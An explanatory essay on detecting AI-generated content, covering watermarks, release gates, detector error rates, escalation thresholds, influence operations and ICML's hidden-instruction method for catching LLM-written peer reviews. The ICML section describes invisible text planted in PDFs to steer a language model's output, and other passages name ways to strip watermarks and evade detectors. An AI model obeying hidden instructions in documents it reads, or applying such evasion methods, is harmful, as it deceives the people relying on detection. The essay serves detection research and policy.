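OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019, partly to see how people used the smaller versions before publishing the largest. In August, when it released the second-largest version, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate on many kinds of generated text. Its research suggested that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s, and did worse if someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on other text).

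By November, OpenAI had a classifier that detected about 95 per cent of text from the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI gave no separate false positive rate. It considered 95 per cent too low for a detector used on its own, yet it released both the model and the classifier. Detection was one of five findings it discussed, and others supported release. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although other researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

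If OpenAI had treated 99.9 per cent as a binding minimum, it would have held back both of the larger models. The delay might have achieved little, because more than five groups had already told the company they had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI also published the largest model partly to help others study detection, whereas a release gate would withhold a model until its output was detectable. Outside researchers can't train a detector on a model's output if they can't obtain any. However, a developer can publish samples of the output without publishing the model, as OpenAI did with its larger models in May 2019.

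### A withdrawn classifier and an unreleased watermark

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a free text detector two months after ChatGPT's public release. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the detector caught 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, even though OpenAI had set the public version's threshold to keep false positives low. At those rates, 74 per cent of flags would be correct if half of all texts were AI-generated, but only 24 per cent if a tenth were. OpenAI advised people not to use the detector as their main basis for decisions. In July 2023 it withdrew the detector because of its low accuracy, but kept ChatGPT online.

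The company had a more accurate method the following year but didn't deploy it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a text watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9 per cent effective on long enough texts. The company then confirmed the watermark in an update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), where it said people could easily remove the mark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or having ChatGPT insert a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI was also concerned about stigma for non-native speakers and the total number of false positives. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 out of 10 million human texts.

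OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. The Decoder noted that the company could mark only its own models' text, so users who disliked the watermark could move to a competitor. But in a worldwide survey OpenAI commissioned, people favoured AI detection by four to one. A release gate that applied to every developer would have removed much of this commercial problem, but not the technical problems.

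In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new text watermark, textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents it as a response to the EU's marking duty, but still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* gives OpenAI's detection rates at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The last column of the table estimates the detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked text are normally distributed with the same spread and that OpenAI used the 1 per cent setting in its editing tests.

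| Passage | Detected at an FPR of 1% | Estimated at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, answers to psychology questions | 80% | 53% |
| 400 tokens, answers to psychology questions | 95% | 81% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, unedited | 92% | 74% |
| The same, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% | 36% |
| The same, up to 25% of words replaced | 17% | 4% |

According to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, detection rates are much lower for mathematics and recipes, where the model has less choice of words. The weaknesses that OpenAI cited in 2024 therefore remain. The law now requires a mark, but Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI will apply it by default only in the EU.

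### Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, in September 2025 with marking and detection as safeguards. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists signed C2PA metadata on all videos from the company's own products, a visible moving watermark on downloads, and internal tools for checking whether a video or recording came from those products. The card reports that harm classifiers blocked between 95.1 and 99.7 per cent of unsafe output in tests, depending on the category, but it gives no error rates for the tools that check origin.

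Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) found that within a week of the launch, people had posted tutorials on removing the visible watermark.

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a clip with Sora, confirmed that its metadata named OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms. Every platform stripped the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. The newspaper also disputed OpenAI's claim that all Sora videos carried the metadata, reporting that the version for software developers added neither the metadata nor the visible watermark. In the system card, OpenAI had promised these marks only for its own products, so that narrower statement may still have been accurate.

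OpenAI didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) repeated the broader claim without mentioning the developer version. It also said the company's internal search tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but again gave no figure. OpenAI closed the Sora product a month later.

Content from generators other than Sora can also lose its metadata on upload. The news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to its images, and later its audio, as a backup for lost metadata. OpenAI also opened a public checking tool, which gives no definite answer when it finds no mark.

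### What a gate would have to specify

A rule that output must be "detectable" would be too vague to apply. The next table uses hypothetical numbers to show what a developer might commit to before releasing a speech generator.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | Version 2.1, in the app and the developer version, at all permitted settings |
| Detector | Version 4, with a fixed threshold |
| Content | Clips of at least ten seconds in ten named languages |
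| False positive cap | Below 0.1% in every combination of language and channel |
| Minimum true positive rate | 95% for original files; 80% after a phone call, a messaging app's compression, added background noise, or playback through a loudspeaker |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit |
| Retests | Every six months, and before any update to the generator or detector |

The Sora case shows why the first row has to include the developer version. Otherwise, a company could pass the test with its app while other businesses used the same model to produce unmarked content.

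The gate should also specify what counts as a false positive. In 2024, OpenAI tested a detector for its image generator DALL·E 3. The detector caught about 98 per cent of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5 per cent of images that weren't AI-generated, but it also flagged 5 to 10 per cent of images from other companies' generators. Those flags are false positives for an investigator who wants to know which company's model made an image, but not for a reader who only wants to know whether it is a photograph.

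### How much testing it would take

By the 3/n rule for a test without errors, the developer needs about 3,000 genuine recordings with no false positives to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. The example has ten languages and five channels (the original file and the four kinds of processing), so there are 50 combinations, and the developer needs

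50 × 3,000 = 150,000

recordings without an error. Testing 150,000 recordings in total and reporting one average wouldn't be enough, because a high rate in one language could disappear in the average.

The developer could collect fewer recordings by passing the same 3,000 in each language through all five channels. It would then need 30,000 originals, preferably each from a different speaker. This works only if people use the channels for similar kinds of speech. If phone calls are mostly casual conversations and the original files are mostly podcasts, the developer would need separate recordings for each channel.

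A rule that allows no errors would also reject good detectors. Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the cap. The chance that it makes no errors on 3,000 recordings is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

If the results are independent, the chance that it makes none across all 50 combinations is less than one in a million. Even if all five channels always gave identical results, the chance would be only about 5 per cent.

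A larger sample lets the developer tolerate a few errors and still show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

| Errors allowed in each combination | Recordings in each combination | Total for 50 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 | about 237,000 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 315,000 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | about 526,000 |

With five errors allowed, the same detector would pass all 50 tests about 96 per cent of the time. The developer has to choose the number of recordings in advance, or it could keep adding them until the result was good enough. Because the detector must pass in every combination, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through the gate if its true rate is at or above the cap in even one.

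Measuring the true positive rate takes much less work. If the detector catches at least 170 of 200 AI-generated clips, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it catches more than 80 per cent of such clips. The generator can produce as many clips as the test requires.

A text generator would probably fail a similar gate. By the estimates above, textGrain would catch only about half of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and about a third of 400-token passages with one word in ten replaced. A developer could pass by limiting the gate to long, unedited text, but the gate would then exclude much of what teachers and moderators check. A gate is easier to justify for images and audio, where watermarks can survive more of the ordinary processing.

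### The case for a gate

The main advantage of tying a model's release to a detector test is that other people can check the result. Two laboratories that run the same detector on the same recordings should count the same errors, whereas a capability threshold often depends on expert judgement about what a model might help someone do.

Setting the limits in advance also makes it harder to lower them when a release date approaches. OpenAI had estimated how accurate a detector would need to be, but it had never committed to that figure, so it could release GPT-2 without meeting it.

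Making a model's release depend on detectable output rewards developers for marking that output. Knott and colleagues argue that as generators improve, their developers will have to build in support for detection to make it reliable, so they should be responsible for whether it works. The rule would apply to the relatively few companies that build large models, not to the many businesses that adapt them. Detection would also help developers keep AI-generated content out of their own training data. They need to do this because a model that learns repeatedly from its own output can deteriorate, which researchers call *model collapse*.

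### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that detectability doesn't measure harm. Knott and colleagues compare their proposal with food labels, which suggests a good reply. A list of ingredients helps people who need to know what is in a food, even though it doesn't certify that the food is healthy. Detection similarly helps against harms that depend on deception, such as a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer. This justifies making detectability a condition of release alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, but not relaxing those tests for a model whose output is easy to detect.

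Developers would also test their own models, choosing the recordings, running the detector and deciding what to publish. Outsiders often can't repeat the test. Cybernews quotes OpenAI as saying that textGrain's limitations were part of the reason it restricted the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. One solution is for an independent laboratory to run the detector on recordings that the developer has never seen. The laboratory could do this without the watermark's secret key.

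Outsiders can also refute a specific claim with much less work than a developer needs to establish it. If the false positive rate were 0.1 per cent, a tester would find five or more false positives in 1,000 independent recordings less than 0.4 per cent of the time. Such a test can't refute a claim of "high accuracy", because the claim doesn't specify a rate. But making release depend on detectable output could make developers less candid. OpenAI published textGrain's poor results after editing when no release depended on them. If a release had depended on them, OpenAI would have had a reason to choose gentler edits. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose which transformations to test.

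A harder objection is that people who download an open-weight model can often disable its watermark. Knott and colleagues reply that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones. If those few comply at release and their licences require users to keep the marking, much of what people build on them should comply too. Developers may also be able to make the marking code difficult to remove. Knott and colleagues concede that state-sponsored groups would ignore the rule. Brookings similarly expects watermarking to work mainly for popular models and to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

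The effect of requiring detectable output before a model's release depends on who uses the models. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of marked clips and no unmarked ones. If 90 per cent of all AI-generated clips come from marked generators, it catches 81 per cent of them. If fraudsters choose unmarked generators for 80 per cent of their clips, it catches only 18 per cent of theirs. The requirement could therefore make most AI-generated content recognisable and still do little to stop the people who cause the most harm.

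Finally, a detector's test results at launch become outdated. OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier, for example, later failed on text from newer models. New generators matter less for a release gate than for a general detector, because a gate covers one version of one generator. But people still find new ways to remove marks, and phone companies and platforms change how they process files. Knott and colleagues accept that there will be an arms race, and would require a detector to be reliable against the attacks known at the time. They leave open whether their rule should also cover generators already in use.

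Regular retests would answer the objection only if failing one had a consequence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could commit to repairing the watermark within 30 days or suspending the affected feature. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a failed retest could block only the release of the next version.

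## Can a detector's flag safely trigger escalation or restrictions?

A developer that lets flags trigger investigations or account limits has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. The required certainty differs between actions, because a needless review does far less harm than a wrongful suspension.

### A threshold for each action

Let p be the probability that a flagged item is AI-generated, which Bayes' rule gives from the base rate and the detector's error rates. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a human-made item, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on an AI-generated one. If the developer acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

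p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a special case of the principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. In the next table, which uses hypothetical amounts, a miss always costs $100 and only the cost of a false alarm changes.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
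| Open a review | $5 | 5% |
| Add a "suspected AI" label | $25 | 20% |
| Suspend the account | $5,000 | 98% |

The formula leaves out the cost of correct decisions, but a review takes staff time even when the flag is right. If a review costs r and prevents harm worth b whenever the item is AI-generated, the developer should open one when p > r/b. With the amounts in the table, this raises the threshold only from 4.8 to 5 per cent.

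The harm from a false alarm is hard to estimate, partly because the developer usually doesn't bear it. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes Marley Stevens, a University of North Georgia student who was accused of using AI on a paper in 2023. She had used Grammarly, a writing tool the university recommended. She got a zero, went on academic probation, spent six months in a misconduct and appeals process, and lost her scholarship. A developer that counted only its own staff time would treat such a case as nearly harmless and set its threshold far too low.

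A developer can't simply use a detector's score as p either. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the same formula to a program that looked for malicious edits, with a false alarm weighted between 1 and 50 times as heavily as a miss. The thresholds that worked best on validation data were consistently higher than the formula's, probably because the program's scores were higher than the actual probability of vandalism. When a false alarm was weighted more than 30 times as heavily as a miss, the formula gave a threshold of about 0.97, but the best threshold in practice was 1, at which the program was no longer useful. A developer could likewise find that its detector is good enough to trigger reviews but that no score justifies a suspension.

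### One day's traffic

Suppose a platform checks 10 million items a day, of which 0.1 per cent are AI-generated. Its detector has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Whenever the detector flags an item, the platform runs a second, independent test with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

| | AI-generated | Human-made | Share AI-generated |
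|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| First test flags | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% |
| Both tests flag | 8,100 | about 2,500 | 76% |

Given the figures in the earlier table, one flag justifies a review and two justify a label, but two are not enough for a suspension. To reach the 98 per cent needed for a suspension, the second test could flag at most about 165 of the 49,950 human-made items, a false positive rate of about 0.3 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

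The second test is still very useful because it shortens the review queue. If each review takes five minutes and a reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, the platform would need about 820 reviewers for the first test's flags and about 150 for the items that both tests flag. However, the platform would miss another 900 AI-generated items a day if it reviewed only the items that both tests flag.

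Reviewers need evidence besides the item itself, because rereading a post rarely reveals who wrote it. They might look at earlier drafts, the account's history, or similar posts elsewhere. Hiding the detector's score until they have formed their own view may also help. Even careful reviewers will make mistakes. If they wrongly upheld 5 per cent of the 2,500 false flags remaining each day, the platform would act against about 125 innocent people a day, or more than 45,000 a year.

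False flags are more likely when a rule applies to accounts instead of single items. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports higher false positive rates when all of an applicant's essays are combined. With a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent per post, a person who writes 100 posts has a 39 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Requiring three flags lowers that to 1.4 per cent, but only if every writer faces the same rate. Someone whose ordinary style sets off the detector 5 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of at least three false flags.

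### When both tests have the same weakness

The figure of 2,500 assumes that the second test treats the first test's false positives like any other human-made items. If f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates and r is the correlation between the tests' errors on human-made items, the share of those items that both tests flag is

f₁f₂ + r × √[f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)]

If the two tests' errors are uncorrelated, the rate of false double flags is 0.025 per cent, or about 2,500 items. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.18 per cent, or about 17,900 items, and reduces the share of double flags that are correct from 76 to 31 per cent. At a correlation of about 0.31, the second test would confirm every mistake the first one makes.

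Two detectors can easily make the same errors. They may have been trained on the same texts, or both may respond to predictable wording, in which case they would tend to wrongly flag the same non-native writers. The false positives of Binoculars and open Pangram were almost unrelated, but Visokay and colleagues left the commercial Pangram 4 out of their combined estimate because its results on AI-generated text were not independent. Pangram 4 and open Pangram come from the same developer and could share training data or methods.

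A second test is most useful when it examines a different kind of evidence. If a detector flagged a post for its style, checking for a watermark or searching the developer's records of its model's output can confirm or weaken the suspicion in a way that another style-based detector can't.

### What a missing flag means

In the example, an item that the first test doesn't flag has only about a 0.01 per cent chance of being AI-generated, mostly because AI-generated items were rare to begin with. If an investigator already has reason to think an item has a 50 per cent chance of being AI-generated and the detector doesn't flag it, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. If someone has edited the item so that the detector would catch only 20 per cent of such cases, the probability falls only to about 45 per cent.

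If neither of two detectors flags a text, that is also weaker evidence of human authorship than it seems. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and open Pangram tended to miss the same AI texts, with a correlation of 0.27 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of AI texts, 1 per cent will get past both when their misses are independent, but 3.4 per cent will when the correlation is 0.27.

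People running deceptive campaigns have particular reasons to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write news items for a local radio station and told it to remove formatting habits that would make them read like AI text. Operators can also change tools. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), one Russian campaign tried to make videos with other companies' AI products, though OpenAI could not independently confirm which ones. A search for OpenAI's own watermark would not have identified those videos as AI-generated.

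Some deceptive content isn't AI-generated. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed research body, the International Burke Institute, that used ChatGPT to promote itself on social media. OpenAI's models hadn't produced the articles on the institute's website. Investigators examined 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some with false author names. A perfect AI-content detector would presumably have cleared most of these articles, since much of the material was real academic writing.

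Signed metadata has the same limit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that a valid credential can document how a file was made but can't prove that the event shown in the file happened. For example, a real photograph of a flood can have a caption that gives the wrong city and year.

### How developers trace influence operations

Developers have often linked public posts to their own models, but the published cases look quite different from a detector flagging a stranger's text. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces one of OpenAI's examples, in which six accounts on X posted comments that matched a batch generated by a single ChatGPT account. Anthropic found a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa identical to text Claude had generated.

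An exact match between a chatbot's output and a public post is much stronger evidence than a style score, because two people are very unlikely to write the same 40 words by chance. The main innocent explanation is that someone copied an existing post into the chatbot, and investigators can rule that out if the model produced the text before anyone published it. But investigators using this method start from a suspicious account and search for its output in public, so it doesn't help a moderator who has only the post.

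Other leads had nothing to do with whether content was AI-generated. Anthropic began its review of the radio operation after a tip from an outside research group. In another case, it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. They shared hosting, and on one day they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

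OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Burke Institute posts because they belonged to a covert campaign. The operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer access, and asked it to hide linguistic clues to their nationality. If a real institute had asked ChatGPT to write the same number of promotional posts under its own name, those posts would also have been AI-generated, but OpenAI would have had much less reason to intervene.

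OpenAI's cases from October 2026 show that a detector might catch only a small part of an influence operation. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, with only a minority of the work devoted to creating fake material. They impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the campaign's front organisation employed local people who interviewed experts and wrote its reports, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. OpenAI rated this campaign's impact the highest of any it had disrupted, yet sincere human authors wrote much of the public content.

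In the Iranian case, operators used ChatGPT to refine nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under seven invented bylines. The false identities made these articles deceptive. A detector might have correctly flagged one as AI-generated, but it couldn't have distinguished it from an article that an honest freelance journalist had polished with ChatGPT.

Changing a detector's threshold won't separate light assistance from fuller use of AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and on versions that language models had rewritten to different degrees. At every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram flagged about 80 per cent of the lightly edited abstracts and about 15 per cent of the originals, some of which may have contained undisclosed AI text. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero flagged about half of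 the lightly edited abstracts and missed 38 per cent of all the rewritten texts. Neither detector is therefore enough on its own to enforce a policy that permits light editing.

### China's three labels

China's rules avoid some of this difficulty by attaching a mild consequence to weak evidence. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, require online platforms to check what users publish for signs of AI generation and add a notice that matches the strength of the evidence.

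| Evidence | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Hidden label in the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

A forensic detector can support only the weakest of these notices, which is sensible. The order of the other two is debatable, because a user who admits to using AI usually has little reason to lie, while metadata can be forged.

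The word "suspected" reduces the harm from a mistaken label but doesn't eliminate it. If a platform labelled everything flagged by the first test in the earlier example, 85 per cent of its "suspected" notices would be on human-made items. Viewers might then ignore the notices, or stop believing authentic footage. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that platforms must also record in the file's metadata whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI. A mistaken label could therefore remain in the file when it is uploaded to another platform. The Measures forbid anyone to harm other people's rights through improper labelling, but they set no maximum error rate or appeals procedure.

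Douyin, a short-video app, tells creators to declare AI use and adds a cautionary tag if its own tools detect undeclared AI content, according to Caixin Global (2025). China Daily (2025) reports harsher consequences on one platform, where undeclared AI content can lead to lower visibility or account suspension after automated detection. The penalty is officially for failing to disclose AI use, but a person whose own work sets off the detector had nothing to disclose. A platform therefore needs much stronger evidence to impose such a penalty than to add a tag.

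### ICML's hidden instructions

In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took unusually severe action over machine-written text. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference divided its peer reviewers into two groups, one that could use language models to understand papers and polish reviews and one that could not use them at all. ICML did not assign anyone who had strongly preferred the permissive rule to the second group.

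ICML found that 506 reviewers in the stricter group had used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews, and deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because the reviewer their authors had designated in return for submitting had broken the rule. ICML removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews because more than half of each person's reviews were machine-written.

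The organisers used hidden instructions rather than a general AI-text detector. In each paper's PDF, they placed text, invisible to a human reader, that instructed a language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form would submit both phrases.

The random choice makes false positives extremely rare. Suppose a human-written review happens to contain ten of the phrases on the list. The chance that ICML picked two of those ten for that paper is

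(10 × 9) / (170,000 × 169,999) ≈ 3 in a billion

Over 40,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match would be about 0.01 per cent, which is also the figure Agarwal and colleagues give for the actual probability of wrongly flagging one or more reviews under the strict policy. A general detector with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent would wrongly flag about 200. The false-match calculation also doesn't depend on how predictable a reviewer's English is, so the method should not disadvantage non-native speakers.

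A person checked every match, mainly to rule out cases where the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and only mentioned it. The announcement doesn't describe an appeal process, though some reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

The method can miss machine-written reviews. Most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time in ICML's tests, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the answer, and the method became publicly known near the start of the review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may have caught only the most careless cases, so the lack of a flag does not show that humans wrote the other 99 per cent of reviews. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, whose work the method builds on, reported better detection results in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). Asking for an invented citation worked in 98.6 per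 cent of machine-written reviews on average, and over 94 per cent of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. Their tests produced no false positives in more than ten thousand reviews.

ICML is a rare case in which AI origin alone could justify a penalty, because the reviewers had agreed not to use AI. The conference said explicitly that it wasn't judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions, and it had warned of the penalty in its *Peer-review Ethics*. But rejecting a paper also punishes the reviewer's co-authors, who may have had no part in the review. This makes a false positive more harmful and the very low error rate essential.

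In 2026, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, instead allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It planned to reject papers that used them extensively without disclosing it. A detector could flag such a paper, but the organisers would also have to establish how much AI the authors had used and whether they had disclosed it.

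### How harm classifiers differ

OpenAI lets harm classifiers block images automatically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports the classifiers' *recall*, the share of rule-breaking images that they catch, which is equivalent to a true positive rate. To measure it, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images, used another model to judge the results, and measured how many would have been stopped by checks on the prompt and the image.

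| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Recall, prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall, image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall, either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Rule-breaking images missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Recall was much lower in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. But the final share of unsafe images was about the same, because the model produced fewer of them before filtering. Recall alone would therefore make this mode look more dangerous than it was. The classifiers still missed one forbidden image in eight, which the final share doesn't show.

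Examining the request and the picture separately also gave OpenAI most of the benefit of two independent tests. If the two checks' misses had been independent, 2.9 per cent of the rule-breaking images would have passed both in standard mode and 12.0 per cent in thinking mode. The actual figures were 3.9 and 12.5 per cent.

The September card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), reports final outcomes instead of recall. The new model's two versions showed an unsafe image in response to 1.09 and 1.41 per cent of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. None of the differences was statistically significant. Dividing the number of blocked cases by the total number of blocked and unsafe cases gives an approximate recall of 95 and 93 per cent for the two versions. The 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0 is about twice the figure in the April card, presumably because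 the tests differed, so results from different cards aren't directly comparable.

Neither card gives an overall false positive rate, and tests with adversarial prompts can't measure how often the system blocks innocent requests. This omission matters less for blocked images than for suspended accounts, because a user whose image is blocked can rephrase the request. OpenAI blocks individual images automatically, but for biological risks it combines automated systems with human reviewers, and it suspends accounts in some cases where it finds an ongoing pattern of misuse. Its watermarks and signed metadata, which each card covers separately, play no role in these decisions.

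### A graded response

A developer could use an AI-content detector in a similar way, starting with small, reversible steps. The table shows one possible procedure for a platform or a model's own publishing tools.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One flag | Record it, with no effect on the user |
| Corroborate | One flag and an item worth the cost of checking | Run a different kind of test and look for linked activity |
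| Review | Two kinds of evidence, or one with serious potential harm | A trained person examines origin, harm and deception |
| Limit | The reviewer finds a probable breach of a specific rule | Add a label or a short hold, and tell the user why |
| Suspend | Strong evidence of a serious or repeated breach | A second person approves the decision, and the user can appeal |

The log should contain the score, the threshold, the versions of the detector and the software that prepared the file, and a hash of the item. Without these, nobody can repeat the test or find everyone affected by a faulty update. The developer should keep the log long enough for appeals but delete records of flags that led to no action. As a rough comparison, China's Measures require providers to keep relevant logs for at least six months when they supply AI content without a visible label at a user's request.

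Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a procedure in which staff detect concerning activity, investigate it and, where the evidence allows, identify who is behind it before banning the accounts. They then use what they have learned to improve their safeguards. An AI-content detector could supply some of the first leads without changing the standard for a ban.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The user needs to know which item the detector flagged and which rule they supposedly broke. They should be able to offer drafts, source files or an explanation of the tools they used. A lack of drafts shouldn't count as proof of guilt, because many people don't keep them. Appeals should also be fast, because one that takes six months, as in Stevens's case, can't restore what a person loses in the meantime.

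The developer should also check for drift each week by running the detector on recent material, such as 10,000 new items known to be human-made, because rescoring a fixed set of texts after each software update won't reveal changes in what people write. At a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, the detector would normally flag about 50 of these items, and more than 71 flags would occur by chance less than once in several hundred weeks.

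The developer can use that number as a cutoff. If the weekly test produces more than 71 flags, the detector stops opening cases until staff have found the cause and reset the threshold. A second rule can cover decisions to suspend accounts. If the developer suspends accounts only when it is 99 per cent sure, an independent audit of 500 randomly chosen suspensions should find about five mistakes at most. Twelve or more would be good evidence that the standard has slipped, since that would happen only about once in 180 audits if the true error rate were 1 per cent. The developer could not rely on successful appeals alone for this check, because many wrongly suspended people never appeal.

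### When waiting is costly

The main argument for automatic action is that the harm may be done before anyone can review a flag. A caller with a cloned voice can persuade an employee to transfer money within a few minutes. Here the developer, or the bank that uses its detector, can apply the same cost rule to a temporary hold instead of a permanent restriction. If a one-hour delay costs an honest customer $10 and a completed fraud costs $5,000, a hold is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud (not of AI generation) exceeds about 0.2 per cent. Some customers may use a synthetic voice because they can't speak, so the bank should also consider whether the payment is unusual. It can use the hour to call the customer back on a known number.

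Applying the same hold to a recording of a politician published the night before an election could do much more harm. An hour's circulation may mislead thousands of voters if the recording is fake, but a day's delay may keep them from hearing an authentic one until after they have voted. If the two mistakes are about equally harmful, a hold is justified only when the probability that the recording is fake exceeds 50 per cent, and a single flag in the earlier example gave only 15 per cent. A "suspected" label would be easier to justify than a block, but even that could help the politician deny a real recording.

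For influence operations, delaying action to investigate a flag often does less harm than it might seem. Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases attracted little or no real engagement, and it stopped several operations before they had built an audience. The widest reach came through state media, which already had an audience. Flagging a text sooner would not have shut those outlets down, although banning the account behind the text can slow production.

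Automatic holds also need a cap, because a change in file formats or a bad software update can cause thousands of false positives at once. In the example, the first test normally flags about 59,000 items a day. The platform could stop new holds at 90,000 and send further flags to staff, who would first check whether the detector had started to flag known human-made items. An attacker might flood the platform with AI-generated posts until the holds stopped. The platform could reduce that risk by setting separate caps for new and established accounts, and by keeping enough reviewers available for the few kinds of content, such as payment requests, where an hour's delay matters most.
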